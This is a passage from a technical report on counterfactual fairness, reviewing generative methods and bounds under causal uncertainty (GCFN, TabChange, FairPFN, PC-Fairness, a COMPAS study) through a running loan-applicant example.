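The two formulas give closer answers when incomes vary less. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues show that the average distance between the two answers is at most twice the standard deviation in the target group. Here the limit is 16 thousand and the actual average is about 12.8 thousand. An analyst can reduce the distance by comparing people within narrower categories, such as people of the same age. If age and similar columns cut the remaining standard deviation to 2 thousand, the answers would differ by at most 4 thousand on average. A must not affect these columns. For example, comparing people within the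 same occupation would hide any effect of group membership on occupation.

#### More than one column

For a single column, rank matching gives the same pairs as the optimal transport method that Black and colleagues used to match whole groups. With several columns, there is no single ranking of people, and the result of optimal transport depends on the units. Suppose group 0 has one person who earns 40 thousand and has been employed for 8 years, and another who earns 50 thousand and has been employed for 2 years. Group 1 has one person who earns 50 thousand and has been employed for 2 years, and another who earns 60 thousand and has been employed for 8 years. The analyst chooses the pairs that minimize the total squared distance. If employment is measured in years, this matches people by income rank, and the person in group 0 who earns 50 thousand gets a counterpart who earns 60 thousand.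 If it is measured in months, this matches people by length of employment, and the counterpart earns 50 thousand.

Another approach matches ranks one column at a time, in causal order. The analyst might first find a person's education percentile within their own group and look up the education level at that percentile in the other group. For income, the analyst would find the person's percentile among members of their own group with the same education, then look up the income at that percentile among members of the other group with the counterfactual education. This method doesn't depend on units, but it needs a causal order for the columns and enough people at each level of education.

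### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder reconstructs the row from the code. To generate counterfactuals, the analyst also gives the decoder the person's group, trains both networks to reconstruct real rows, then decodes each person's code with the group changed. Most such methods use a variational autoencoder, which makes the code random and keeps its overall distribution close to a standard distribution, usually a normal one.

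The code stands in for the background factors, so it should contain everything about the person except the effects of A. If it still contains some of those effects, the counterfactual changes too little. Suppose the network subtracts only 5 of the 10 thousand gap from group 1's incomes when it computes the code. It can still reconstruct every row perfectly by adding the 5 back, but applicant 6's counterfactual income will be 52 instead of 57. Several methods therefore add a penalty during training that pushes the codes to be similar in the two groups. mCEVAE compares the distributions of the codes directly, while ADVAE trains a second network to predict the group from the code and rewards the encoder when that network fails. DCEVAE divides the background into two variables.

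Even a perfect penalty doesn't determine the counterfactual income. Suppose the code for group 0 is (income − 45)/8. The code for group 1 could then be (income − 55)/8 or its negative. Either way, the code has a standard normal distribution in both groups and the decoder can recover every income exactly, so training doesn't favour either option. Applicant 6 has a code of 0.25, which decodes to a group 1 income of 57 with the first option and 53 with the second. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues criticise all three methods for this ambiguity, and also because traces of the protected attribute may remain in the code.

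### Adversarial generators and a consistency proof

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues propose a method without a code, which they call GCFN. It trains two networks against each other:

1. A generator takes a person's row and produces two versions of the features that A affects, one for each group.
2. The program replaces the generated version for the person's actual group with their real features.
3. A discriminator looks at both versions and guesses which one is real.
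4. The generator learns to make this guess as hard as possible. A separate penalty makes it reproduce the person's real features accurately.
5. A prediction model then trains on the real data, with a penalty for giving different predictions for a person's real and generated features.

The proof shows that, with enough data and successful training, the generator converges to one of the two formulas above. Which one depends on the network's starting values and the training algorithm. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues therefore train ten generators and apply the penalty from whichever makes the prediction model look least fair. This protects against using the wrong formula only if at least one of the ten converges to the right one, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that both formulas appear.

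The proof covers only one continuous feature. With several continuous features, infinitely many smooth generators fit the data equally well. In the test on the Adult census data, the generator had to change marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer, most of which are categorical. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of table most auditors have.

The prediction model also leaves out A, on the grounds that including it could only make predictions less fair. The loan table is a counterexample, because the skill rule is counterfactually fair under model 1 only by using A to cancel the income gap. To be counterfactually fair, a rule that uses income alone would have to treat 47 and 57 the same, 57 and 67 the same, and so on. If higher incomes never reduce the chance of approval, such a rule must give everyone the same chance.

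On simulated law school records, GCFN scored up to about 30% higher than earlier methods on accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness. On the COMPAS reoffending data, it was slightly more accurate than the official score (67.5% against 66.4%). The false positive rate for Black defendants fell from 42% to 35%, while the false negative rate rose from 27% to 30%. These error rates measure how well predictions match actual reoffending, not whether the generated rows are right.

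### Diffusion models and TabChange

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic rows by removing the noise in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, the analyst adds some noise to a person's row, then removes it with the model's group input set to the other group. If the analyst adds too little noise, the row keeps features that fit only the original group, and if they add too much, so little information about the person remains that the model produces a row describing someone else.

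*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) compares a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder with its own method, which first checks whether a generator is needed. The method measures the mutual information between the protected attribute and every other column. Mutual information is zero when two columns are unrelated and grows as one becomes more useful for predicting the other. If no column's mutual information with the attribute exceeds 0.1, the method only flips the attribute. Otherwise it trains an autoencoder with a penalty that removes the attribute from the encoded representation.

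Dahal and Kacker count a generated row as valid if it satisfies rules mined from the dataset and no competing method produces a valid row closer to the original. The table gives some of their results.

| Data and attribute changed | Autoencoder | Diffusion | TabChange | What TabChange did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 12.2% | 3.8% | 100% | flip |
| Adult, sex | 32.8% | 4.8% | 63.9% | generate |
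| German credit, sex | 37.5% | 7.5% | 45.0% | flip |
| Bank marketing, age | 11.0% | 85.3% | 3.8% | generate |
| US public health coverage, sex | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% | generate |

TabChange had the highest share in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute. But the measure favours small changes, and an attribute flip is the smallest change possible. For applicant 6, an income of 47 thousand would score higher than one of 57 thousand, because many people in group 1 earn 47 thousand and that row is closer to the original. A high score therefore doesn't show that the method found what the person would have earned.

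The German credit result also casts doubt on the 0.1 threshold. Sex had a mutual information of at most 0.04 with any other column, so TabChange flipped it, yet only 45% of the flipped rows satisfied the rules, compared with 85% of the autoencoder's rows. This may be because the threshold is applied to each column separately, while a rule can involve several columns together.

A weak statistical relationship can still matter for a decision. Suppose group membership raises income by 7 thousand instead of 10. With a standard deviation of 8 and groups of equal size, the mutual information is about 0.09, so TabChange would flip A and leave income unchanged. None of the income rule's eight decisions would change in this test, although adding or subtracting the 7 thousand would change four of them.

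### Letting statistics decide which columns may change

Mutual information doesn't show why two columns are related. A more elaborate screening method, in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. It is designed for organisations that jointly train a model without sharing their raw data, such as a bank with account histories and an employer with income records for the same people. The method needs to sort every column into one of three groups: columns that A does not affect, which stay fixed; columns through which A may legitimately influence the decision, which may change; and forbidden proxies.

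Each organisation tries to predict one of its columns from the others, once with a privacy-protected summary of A and once without. If the summary improves the prediction, or if the errors made without it are still related to A, the column becomes a candidate for the second or third role. The method doesn't require a causal graph, and Wasif and colleagues say that it doesn't identify causes. They leave the final choice of roles to a policy that people can inspect.

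That caution is necessary because the screening can miss columns that A affects and flag columns that it doesn't. Suppose an employer records both annual income and monthly pay. Each predicts the other perfectly, so a summary of A adds nothing and both columns look unaffected by A, even if A changes both. Suppose instead that the table has income and the score from a test that measures skill exactly. Under model 1, the score equals income minus 10A. Knowing A would therefore improve a prediction of the score from income, so the screening would flag the score even though A does not affect it.

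Across three datasets on credit, healthcare and criminal justice, the share of decisions that changed was up to 98% lower with Wasif and colleagues' method than with other methods. The assigned roles determine which columns can change, so how meaningful a low share is depends on how well those roles were assigned.

#### Learning without a given graph

Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, also try to avoid specifying a graph. They acknowledge that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model, so they replace the graph with two general assumptions: that nothing in the data affects the protected attribute, and that the relationship between the outcome and its direct causes is the same in every group, while other relationships may vary.

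The CLAIRE method uses a variational autoencoder to generate counterfactual rows, averaging 20 samples for each. It then trains a prediction model on a new description of each person. One penalty makes this description similar for the real and counterfactual rows. Another discourages the model from using features whose relationship with the outcome differs between groups, since these are less likely to be causes of the outcome.

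On a survey of 20,412 law students, CLAIRE predicted first-year grades with a root mean squared error of 0.91. The error was 0.93 for Kusner and colleagues' method, which used the graph that the researchers treated as true, and 0.90 for a model that used every column. On the Adult dataset, CLAIRE was about 78% accurate. Kusner and colleagues' method was 74.5% accurate, the same as predicting one answer for everyone.

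Ma, Zhang and Guo also tested the older method with a wrong causal graph. They simulated data in which the outcome caused a feature, then reversed that arrow in the graph they gave the method. Its prediction error fell from 1.34 to 1.30, but the distance between its predictions in different counterfactual worlds rose from 3.07 to 3.79. An analyst who chose the graph with the lower error would have picked the wrong graph and a less fair model.

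### Combining the actual and counterfactual predictions

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, run an ordinary prediction model on a person's factual and counterfactual rows and average the two predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population. If the counterfactual row is correct, the person would get the same average in either group, so the combined prediction is counterfactually fair.

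Under the income rule, with equal groups and model 1, applicant 6 gets 0 for the actual row and 1 for the counterfactual row, for a combined score of 0.5. Applicants 2, 3 and 7 also score 0.5, applicants 1 and 5 score 1, and applicants 4 and 8 score 0. Arévalo and Oliva also average two predictions, but they flip only A, which would not change the income rule's predictions.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the original model is as accurate as possible, no counterfactually fair model can be more accurate than this average. The proof assumes that background factors are independent of A and that a person's row and group determine those factors exactly. They also calculate the cost of fairness. For a numerical forecast, the mean squared error rises by

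Var(A) × the average squared effect of A on the outcome, given the background factors.

If a lender forecasts savings for two groups of equal size, and membership in group 1 adds 10 thousand to a person's savings, requiring fairness raises the mean squared error by 0.25 × 10² = 25, because every forecast moves 5 thousand from its best value to the midpoint between the groups. If group membership A has no effect on the outcome once the background factors are known, requiring fairness does not raise the error.

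When the counterfactual rows are estimates, the unfairness that errors can cause depends on how much the prediction changes with income. If no estimate is off by more than ε, and the prediction changes by at most L per unit of income, the average remaining unfairness is at most Lε. The lottery from earlier in the report has L = 1/40 per thousand, so an error of 4 thousand, the difference between 57 and 53, allows a gap of up to 0.1. But the bound uses the largest error for any applicant, and the estimates from models 1 and 2 differ by 22 thousand for applicant 4. An error that large allows a gap of up to 0.55. A yes-or-no rule has no such bound, because a tiny error can move someone across the cut-off.

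Generated rows may also be unlike any the prediction model was trained on. Zhou and colleagues address this by adding these rows to the training data with each person's original outcome. On simulated law school data, this version was more accurate and fairer than two earlier methods, including Kusner and colleagues'.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* applies the same idea to a range of likely outcomes instead of a single forecast. Suppose a model forecasts savings of 10 thousand from a person's actual row and 14 thousand from their counterfactual row. The method scores each possible outcome by its average distance from the two forecasts and keeps those that score no higher than a limit. With a limit of 5 thousand, it keeps everything from 7 to 17 thousand, whichever group the person is in. The limit is set by testing the procedure on other people, so that the range contains the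 true outcome for, say, 90% of people.

This coverage guarantee holds even if the counterfactual rows are wrong, as long as the analyst fixed the procedure for making them beforehand, because calibration corrects for any fixed scoring method. So 90% coverage on real data is not evidence that the person's counterfactual row is right.

### Foundation models pretrained on simulated causal data

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that can make predictions for a new table without further training, because it has already practised on a huge number of other tables. TabPFN is a widely used example whose practice tables come from randomly generated causal models. *FairPFN* adapts this approach to remove the effect of a protected attribute. The researchers trained it for about three days on one graphics card, using some 1.5 million simulated causal mechanisms. For each one, the program:

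1. generates a random network of causes and effects, and picks a protected attribute with two values and no causes of its own;
2. simulates people's features and outcomes, including any effects of the protected attribute;
3. deletes the arrows leaving the protected attribute and simulates the outcomes again;
4. gives the model the original data and trains it to predict the second set of outcomes.

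An analyst gives FairPFN a table and specifies which column is protected. The model returns predictions in a single pass, with no causal graph or counterfactual row to inspect. Its answer depends on the simulated mechanisms it was trained on. These are mostly weighted sums with added noise, so a fixed shift like model 1 is probably much more common among them than a reversal like model 2. If so, training would lead FairPFN to favour model 1, even though a lender's data fit both equally well.

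In 600 simulated datasets, FairPFN offered one of the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy 40% of the time. It usually kept the average effect of the protected attribute on predictions within 0.2 of zero, and the worst results were mostly on datasets with fewer than 250 people. When the attribute had a strong effect, FairPFN sometimes overcorrected and favoured the disadvantaged group.

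On real law school and Adult data, the estimated average effect was below 0.01. The largest change for any law student was under 0.05. For Adult, the paper's text gives a maximum below 0.2, but a figure caption gives a maximum of 0.75 and an average of 0.01. This discrepancy matters for individual fairness because a change of 0.75 would mean that someone's predicted chance of a high income depended mostly on race, even though the average effect was close to zero.

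FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier if another variable in the data affects the protected attribute, or if there are several protected attributes. The output gives no sign of this. In the law school test, removing the effect of race also made predictions more strongly related to sex.

#### TabPFN without a fairness objective

Training on causal simulations alone doesn't make a model fair. The original TabPFN learns to predict actual outcomes, so if group membership affects an outcome, an accurate prediction should reflect that effect. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) compared TabPFN and a version with extra training with three conventional models on four datasets. Both TabPFN versions were usually among the most accurate, but their improvements in fairness were moderate and inconsistent.

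On bank data, TabPFN's equalized odds gap was 0.09 for one protected attribute and 0.14 for the other, compared with 0.58 and 0.12 for logistic regression. Liu and colleagues also removed 70% of certain groups from the training data, such as women in the Adult dataset who worked long hours. The gap in favourable predictions was then 0.23 for TabPFN and 0.16 for a random forest, though the two models were equally accurate.

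These are all group measures. The study also reports a "flip consistency rate", which measures how many predictions stayed the same after the researchers reversed the relationship between the outcome and an artificial column they had added. The name sounds like an individual test, but the rate doesn't show what would happen if someone's race or sex were different.

### Validating against a truth nobody observed

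Researchers can check a generated row against the true counterfactual only in simulated data, where they write the equations themselves. They can then compute everyone's true counterfactual and hide it from the method. In a test of this kind, Zhou and colleagues showed that their method and two others were perfectly fair when given the true counterfactuals, and that theirs had the lowest error.

Tests on "real" data often score a method against counterfactuals that come from a model. For the law school test, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on the actual records, used it to simulate students, and took its counterfactuals as the truth. The FairPFN paper assumed a causal graph for each real dataset, fitted its equations with the Python library DoWhy, and computed counterfactuals from them. Ma, Zhang and Guo used causal models from earlier papers as the ground truth. In each case,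 a good score shows that a method agrees with the chosen model.

Suppose two researchers evaluate rank matching and rank reversal on the eight loan applicants. One assumes model 1 and finds that rank matching has no error, while rank reversal is off by 10.75 thousand on average. The other assumes model 2 and gets exactly the opposite result, and neither would see any sign of a problem.

Sometimes a method's fairness is measured with the counterfactuals it generates. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues avoid ranking methods on real data because the true counterfactuals are unobservable. But when they plot accuracy against fairness on Adult, they measure fairness with rows from their own generator. Their prediction model was penalized in training for treating real rows and their generated counterparts differently, so the plot shows only that the penalty works as designed.

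The choice of measure can also hide errors. Ma, Zhang and Guo compare the distribution of predictions if everyone were in one group with the distribution if everyone were in another. Under model 2, the skill rule would approve applicants 3, 4, 5 and 6 if everyone were in group 0, and applicants 1, 2, 7 and 8 if everyone were in group 1. Every decision changes, but the rule approves four people each time, so the distance between the distributions is zero. An auditor should compare each person's two predictions before averaging.

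### Checks that remain possible

Although no check can confirm a counterfactual row for a real person, several can expose a bad generator. For example, an auditor can convert everyone in group 0 to group 1 and compare the results with real members of group 1. This can be done by comparing averages, spreads and relationships between columns, or by training a classifier to tell the generated rows from the real ones. If the classifier does much better than chance on rows it wasn't trained on, something is wrong with the generator.

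This comparison assumes that the groups have the same background factors, at least among people who match on the columns A does not affect. If region explained the whole income gap, as in the previous section's example, a generator that reproduced group 1's incomes would be wrong.

Another check is to convert a row to the other group and back. If a person's row and group determine their background factors, the result should match the original row. The next table shows both checks for four ways of filling in applicant 6's income, assuming the groups have the same background factors.

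| Method | Applicant 6's income in group 1 | Reproduces group 1's incomes | Returns to 47 when converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | 47 | no | yes |
| Rank matching | 57 | yes | yes |
| Rank reversal | 53 | yes | yes |
| Random member of group 1 | varies | yes | rarely |

The checks rule out the flip and the random draw but can't separate 57 from 53.

Each generated row should also describe a person who could exist. An auditor can check that columns don't contradict each other and that columns A can't affect haven't changed. Rules mined from the data, like those in TabChange, can find less obvious problems, though they may also reject rows that are unusual but possible. When it is unclear whether A affects a column, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues suggest letting that column change, as a cautious choice without a guarantee.

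Finally, the auditor can repeat the procedure with different random starting values, different samples of the data and at least one different type of method, then compare the verdicts for each person. If applicant 6's decision changes under eight of ten generators and stays the same under two, the auditor should report the split, because an average would hide it. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. A residual regression and a rank-matching program will both put applicant 6 near 57, since both assume that someone who earns more than most of their own group would also earn more than most of the other group if they belonged to it. To find out how much that assumption matters, the auditor has to vary it deliberately in a sensitivity analysis.

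## Reporting bounds when the causal model is uncertain

Many causal models fit the data, and a program that fills in applicant 6's missing row has to use one of them. In partial identification, the analyst instead states some assumptions, considers every model that satisfies them and reproduces the data, and reports the smallest and largest values those models produce.

### A bound worked by hand

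The income rule approves 1/4 of group 0 and 3/4 of group 1. Suppose the protected attribute A is unconfounded, meaning that nothing affects both a person's group and the background factors behind their income. Both groups then contain the same mix of four types of people, defined by the decision each person would get in each group.

| Type of person | Decision in group 0 | Decision in group 1 | Share under model 1 | Share under model 2 |
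|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approved | approve | approve | 1/4 | 0 |
| Approved only in group 1 | refuse | approve | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Approved only in group 0 | approve | refuse | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always refused | refuse | refuse | 1/4 | 0 |

Let s be the share of people approved only in group 1, and r the share approved only in group 0. Group 0's approval rate is r plus the share who are always approved, which gives 1/4. Group 1's is s plus the same share, which gives 3/4. Subtracting one from the other gives s − r = 1/2. The share of people whose decision depends on their group is therefore

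s + r = 1/2 + 2r.

Since r is part of group 0's approval rate, it lies between 0 and 1/4, so the share of changed decisions lies between 1/2 and 1.

Models 1 and 2 of the loan table reach the lower and upper bounds, respectively. Under model 1, everyone would earn 10 thousand more in group 1 than in group 0, so nobody would lose an approval by moving to group 1. This makes r zero, and 4 of 8 decisions change. Under model 2, which reverses people's ranks, applicants 4 and 5 would get the loan only in group 0, so r is 1/4 and all 8 decisions change.

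For any approval rates p and q, the same argument gives a range from |p − q| to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. The skill rule approves half of each group, so its range is 0 to 1, and models 1 and 2 again attain both ends. Equal approval rates don't establish whether anyone's decision depends on their group, but unequal rates prove that some people's decisions do, provided A is unconfounded.

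Bounds can be wider for a question about fewer people. Of the people in group 0 whom the income rule refuses, between 2/3 and all would be approved in group 1. But for applicant 6 alone, given an income of 47 thousand, the probability of approval in group 1 could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The table is consistent with a model in which applicant 6 would have earned 44 thousand in group 1, like applicant 4, and been refused there too.

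These bounds depend on A being unconfounded. If region explains the whole income gap, as in an earlier example, changing A changes no decisions under the income rule, so the share of changed decisions is 0, outside the range of 1/2 to 1. Without any assumption about hidden causes, the range is 0 to 1 for every rule.

### Bounds from a known graph

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turn this calculation into a linear program that works for any known causal graph whose variables have a limited number of values:

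1. For each variable, list every way it could respond to its direct causes. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has four possible responses, like the four types above.
2. Treat the share of people with each combination of responses as an unknown.
3. Require the shares to add up to 1 and to reproduce how often each kind of row appears in the data.
4. Find the smallest and largest counterfactual effect that any such set of shares allows.

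The effect is the counterfactual chance of a given prediction minus the actual chance, among people with the same chosen features, so it can be negative. The analyst can include every causal route from the protected attribute or only those they consider unfair. The bounds are as narrow as the data and graph allow, because every causal model with that graph corresponds to some set of shares.

To reach a verdict, the auditor sets a tolerance τ. The predictor passes if the whole range lies between −τ and τ, and fails if the whole range lies above τ or below −τ. Otherwise the data do not determine the verdict.

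Wu and colleagues computed ranges for eight groups of people in the Adult census data, defined by age, education and marital status. At a tolerance of 0.1, four groups failed, with ranges such as 0.442 to 0.529. One passed, with a range of −0.036 to 0.098, and the other three were undetermined. An earlier method by some of the same researchers gave wider ranges and left four groups undetermined.

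If the causal model allows hidden common causes, the data may not narrow the bounds at all. In a simulation with one hidden common cause, Wu and colleagues found ranges such as −0.455 to 0.545 for an effect whose true value was 0.151. All four ranges they report for this simulation are exactly 1 wide, so the data did not restrict the counterfactual probability to anything narrower than 0 to 1.

The program also grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable can respond to two yes-or-no causes in 16 possible ways, to three in 256, and to four in 65,536. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by listing responses only for the variables that make the answer ambiguous. An auditor who can run the lender's classifier knows exactly how the decision responds to its inputs, so they need to list responses only for the applicants' features.

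### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Ruling out hidden causes is often unrealistic, but allowing any amount of hidden confounding can make the range too wide to be useful. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst sets a limit on the strength of the hidden causes, computes the result, and repeats the calculation with other limits.

Suppose region explains part of the 10 thousand income gap in the loan example, and group membership raises everyone's income by the rest.

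| Part of the gap due to region | Changed decisions, income rule | Changed decisions, skill rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 thousand | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 thousand | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 8 thousand | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 10 thousand | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The skill rule passes as long as region explains no more than 2 thousand of the gap. Someone who knows the local labour market can judge whether region is likely to explain more than that.

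*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to predictors that use error terms, like the Level 3 law school predictor. In its version of the law school graph, race affects earlier grades and the entrance exam score, and grades also affect the exam score. Model A assumes that the error terms for grades and exam scores are independent. Model B allows a correlation p between them, which would arise if something unrecorded, such as school quality, affected both.

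The researchers first build a predictor that is fair under model A. They then fit model B with p fixed, use it to generate each student's counterfactual grades and scores, and give these to the predictor. If model A were right, the predictions would not change. The average squared change measures how unfair the predictor would be if model B were right. Data can't identify p in this setting, so the researchers plot the unfairness for a range of values of p.

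On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly for small correlations, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model's form caused the first rise and numerical instability the second. Negative correlations led to less unfairness than positive ones. A second study predicted the health of staff in the UK's National Health Service from their satisfaction with their jobs, managers and organisation. It involved three correlations, so the researchers used an optimiser to search for the worst combination within the limit.

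In both studies, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without. But the studies measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, as the average squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the ordinary predictions would change if someone's race changed. The figures are also all averages, so an auditor handling one person's complaint would need that person's own change in prediction.

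#### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

Kilbertus and colleagues allow hidden causes that connect two features, but region in the loan example connects a feature with the protected attribute. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden causes that connect the protected attribute with the outcome, with features it affects, or with recorded features that influence it.

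A number Γ ≥ 1 limits the strength of hidden confounding by restricting how much more or less common a hidden characteristic can be in one group than in the whole population. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Suppose two groups of loan applicants are the same size and half of all applicants live in a high-wage region. With Γ = 2, between a third and two thirds of group 1 could live there. If 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 lived there, Γ would have to be at least 9.

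For a given Γ, Schröder and colleagues bound three effects. The direct effect is the protected attribute's own influence on the prediction, and the indirect effect runs through features that the attribute changes. The spurious effect is a difference between groups that the attribute doesn't cause, such as one that arises from where their members were born. They then train a neural network to make accurate predictions while limiting the worst case for each effect. All three effects are group averages, and Schröder and colleagues distinguish their standard from counterfactual fairness.

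### Requiring fairness under several models

An organisation can look for a rule that is fair whichever model is right, instead of reporting a range. Russell, Kusner and colleagues explain in *When Worlds Collide* why requiring exact fairness under every model is too strict. Each model produces different counterfactual rows and so adds constraints, until only constant classifiers satisfy them all.

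In the loan example, a rule must treat an income of m in group 0 like m + 10 in group 1 under model 1, and like 100 − m in group 1 under model 2. A rule that satisfies both conditions must treat incomes of 53 and 37 in group 0 alike, because 53 corresponds to 63 in group 1 under model 1, and 37 corresponds to 63 under model 2. Such a rule can depend only on how far someone's income is from their group's average. If higher incomes also never reduce the chance of approval, everyone must have the same chance.

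Russell and colleagues therefore let the prediction change by up to ε. If a model gives a distribution of counterfactual rows instead of a single row, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. During training, they penalize any change beyond ε under any of the models and increase the penalty's weight until the condition holds.

Even this can leave little difference between applicants' chances of approval. Suppose the lender's approval probability rises linearly with adjusted income, and no applicant's probability may change by more than 0.1 under either loan model. Model 2 moves applicant 4's adjusted income by 22 thousand, so the probability can rise by at most 0.1/22 per thousand. The best and worst applicants' adjusted incomes differ by 19 thousand, so their approval probabilities would differ by less than 0.09.

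Russell and colleagues tested the method with two causal models of the law school data and two of the COMPAS reoffending data. Predictions became more accurate as ε increased, and on COMPAS they were more accurate than a constant classifier even with strict limits. The researchers required the condition to hold for at least 95% of people, so up to one person in twenty could have a larger change than the limit allows.

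They reject giving each model a probability and averaging, because the averaged prediction can be very unfair to someone under one or all of the models. Averages can also mislead in reports. If an auditor gave models 1 and 2 equal weight, the skill rule would change an average of 4 decisions out of 8, a result that neither model gives.

Different models can also represent moral disagreements. If some people think hours of study should count in an applicant's favour regardless of race, one model can leave those hours unchanged when the applicant's race is changed in the counterfactual. But the method protects people only from unfairness under the models on the list. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked where the list would come from, since someone who doesn't know the true causal model often has only observational data.

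#### Learning without a list of models

Duong, Li and Xu (2023), in *Achieving counterfactual fairness with imperfect structural causal model*, try to avoid the list. They train one network to summarise each person's features and two others to predict the outcome from that summary. Only one predictor also receives the protected attribute. The summarising network is trained to make the outcome predictable while keeping the gap between the two predictors small, so that the protected attribute adds nothing useful.

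This condition does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. If repayment depended only on income, a summary consisting of income alone would satisfy the condition, because knowing someone's group would not improve the forecast. But a lender using this summary could adopt the income rule, which is unfair under both loan models. The method of Duong and colleagues also produces a predictor rather than a range, so it doesn't show an auditor how much depends on the unknown causal model.

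### When some arrows have no direction

An auditor may know only part of the causal graph. Causal discovery algorithms test which columns are independent when others are held fixed. Several graphs often imply the same pattern of independence, so the algorithms leave some links without a direction. If the link between race and postcode has no direction, postcode is only a possible descendant of race.

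Su, Tan and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, compute bounds when the causal graph is uncertain. Their algorithm sorts features into definite descendants of the protected attribute, definite non-descendants and possible descendants. It then computes the effect for each combination of possible descendants among the features that describe the person, and reports the smallest and largest effects. Ten such possible descendants give 1,024 combinations, far fewer than the number of possible complete graphs.

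In a simulation with 20 variables, all four ranges contained the true effect. Three of them also contained zero, although the true effects were −0.055, 0.211 and 0.146. An auditor who treated any range containing zero as a pass would have missed two substantial effects.

Su and colleagues also use the bounds to adjust a model's predictions. On the Adult data, this reduced measured unfairness from 0.193 to 0.043 and accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. Results on COMPAS and US public health insurance data were similar. To measure unfairness, the researchers randomly chose one graph compatible with the algorithm's output and treated it as true, so the figures depend on that choice.

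In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) groups related variables, such as an applicant's medical test results, into clusters and learns only the links between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests. The method lists candidate sets of clusters to adjust for, at least one of which is right for the true graph, and penalises the worst unfairness across these sets. It assumes there are no hidden common causes.

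It also aims for a weaker standard, interventional fairness, which compares the predictions if everyone were in one group with the predictions if everyone were in another, holding fixed any features an employer may legitimately use. Chikahara notes that this standard applies to groups, so a rule can pass even if every individual decision would change, as the skill rule does under model 2. Loftus and colleagues argue that substantial claims about fairness to an individual require assumptions about how a person's outcome as a member of one group relates to the same person's outcome as a member of the other.

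### A study of COMPAS scores

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, examined the scores that the COMPAS tool gave to criminal defendants. They reduced every variable to two values:

| Variable | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Race | African-American | everyone else |
| Sex | female | male |
| Age | under 30 | over 30 |
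| Charge | misdemeanour | felony |
| Prior offences | 2 or fewer | more than 2 |
| COMPAS score (1 to 10) | 5 or lower | above 5 |

The researchers narrowed down the possible graphs with Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. They then ruled out direct links between the protected attributes, arrows from the charge or prior offences to a protected attribute, and arrows from the current charge to prior offences. They allowed a hidden common cause wherever one was possible. This left a single graph for each protected attribute.

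One paper proves that a hidden factor with a limited number of values can reproduce both the observed data and the counterfactual quantity of any causal model with the same graph. Its program starts from random equations and probabilities, then repeatedly draws new ones that fit the data, calculating the counterfactual effect each time. The researchers discarded the first 2,000 draws, kept the next 4,000, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the calculated effects. In a simulation with 50,000 people, these ranges contained the true effects.

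#### Sex and the two-value coding

The table shows how being male would change a woman's chance of a high score.

| Prior offences | Charge | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | misdemeanour | 0.079 to 0.474 |
| 2 or fewer | felony | −0.063 to 0.310 |
| more than 2 | misdemeanour | −0.356 to 0.066 |
| more than 2 | felony | −0.408 to −0.020 |

Rho and colleagues conclude that a woman with few prior offences would tend to get a higher score if she were male, while a woman with many would tend to get a lower one. Two of the four ranges contain zero, so the data are compatible with no effect for those women.

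The coding, which treats a woman with 3 prior offences the same as one with 20, may also explain part of the reversal. The graph has no direct arrow from sex to the score, so sex can affect the score only through the charge or prior offences. If felonies and prior offences raise scores, the effect can't be negative for a woman in the lower category for both, because in the counterfactual she can only stay there or move up. It can't be positive for a woman in the higher category for both, because she can only stay there or move down. These are the two cases whose ranges exclude zero. An auditor could test this explanation by repeating the analysis with more categories, which the method allows.

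#### Race and the missing arrows

The counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero, and Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. But the graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the effect would be zero whatever the scores were.

The spurious effect is between 0.235 and 0.277. With no causal path, it must equal the whole observed gap between the groups, and the share of defendants with high scores was 0.254 higher among African-Americans. The range is narrow because, under this graph, sampling error is the only source of uncertainty about the effect. Changing someone's race would make no difference under the graph, although Rho and colleagues describe the effect as the increase that someone of another race would have seen if they had been African-American. They argue that the gap may still be unfair, because an algorithm could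 infer race from something like a defendant's zip code.

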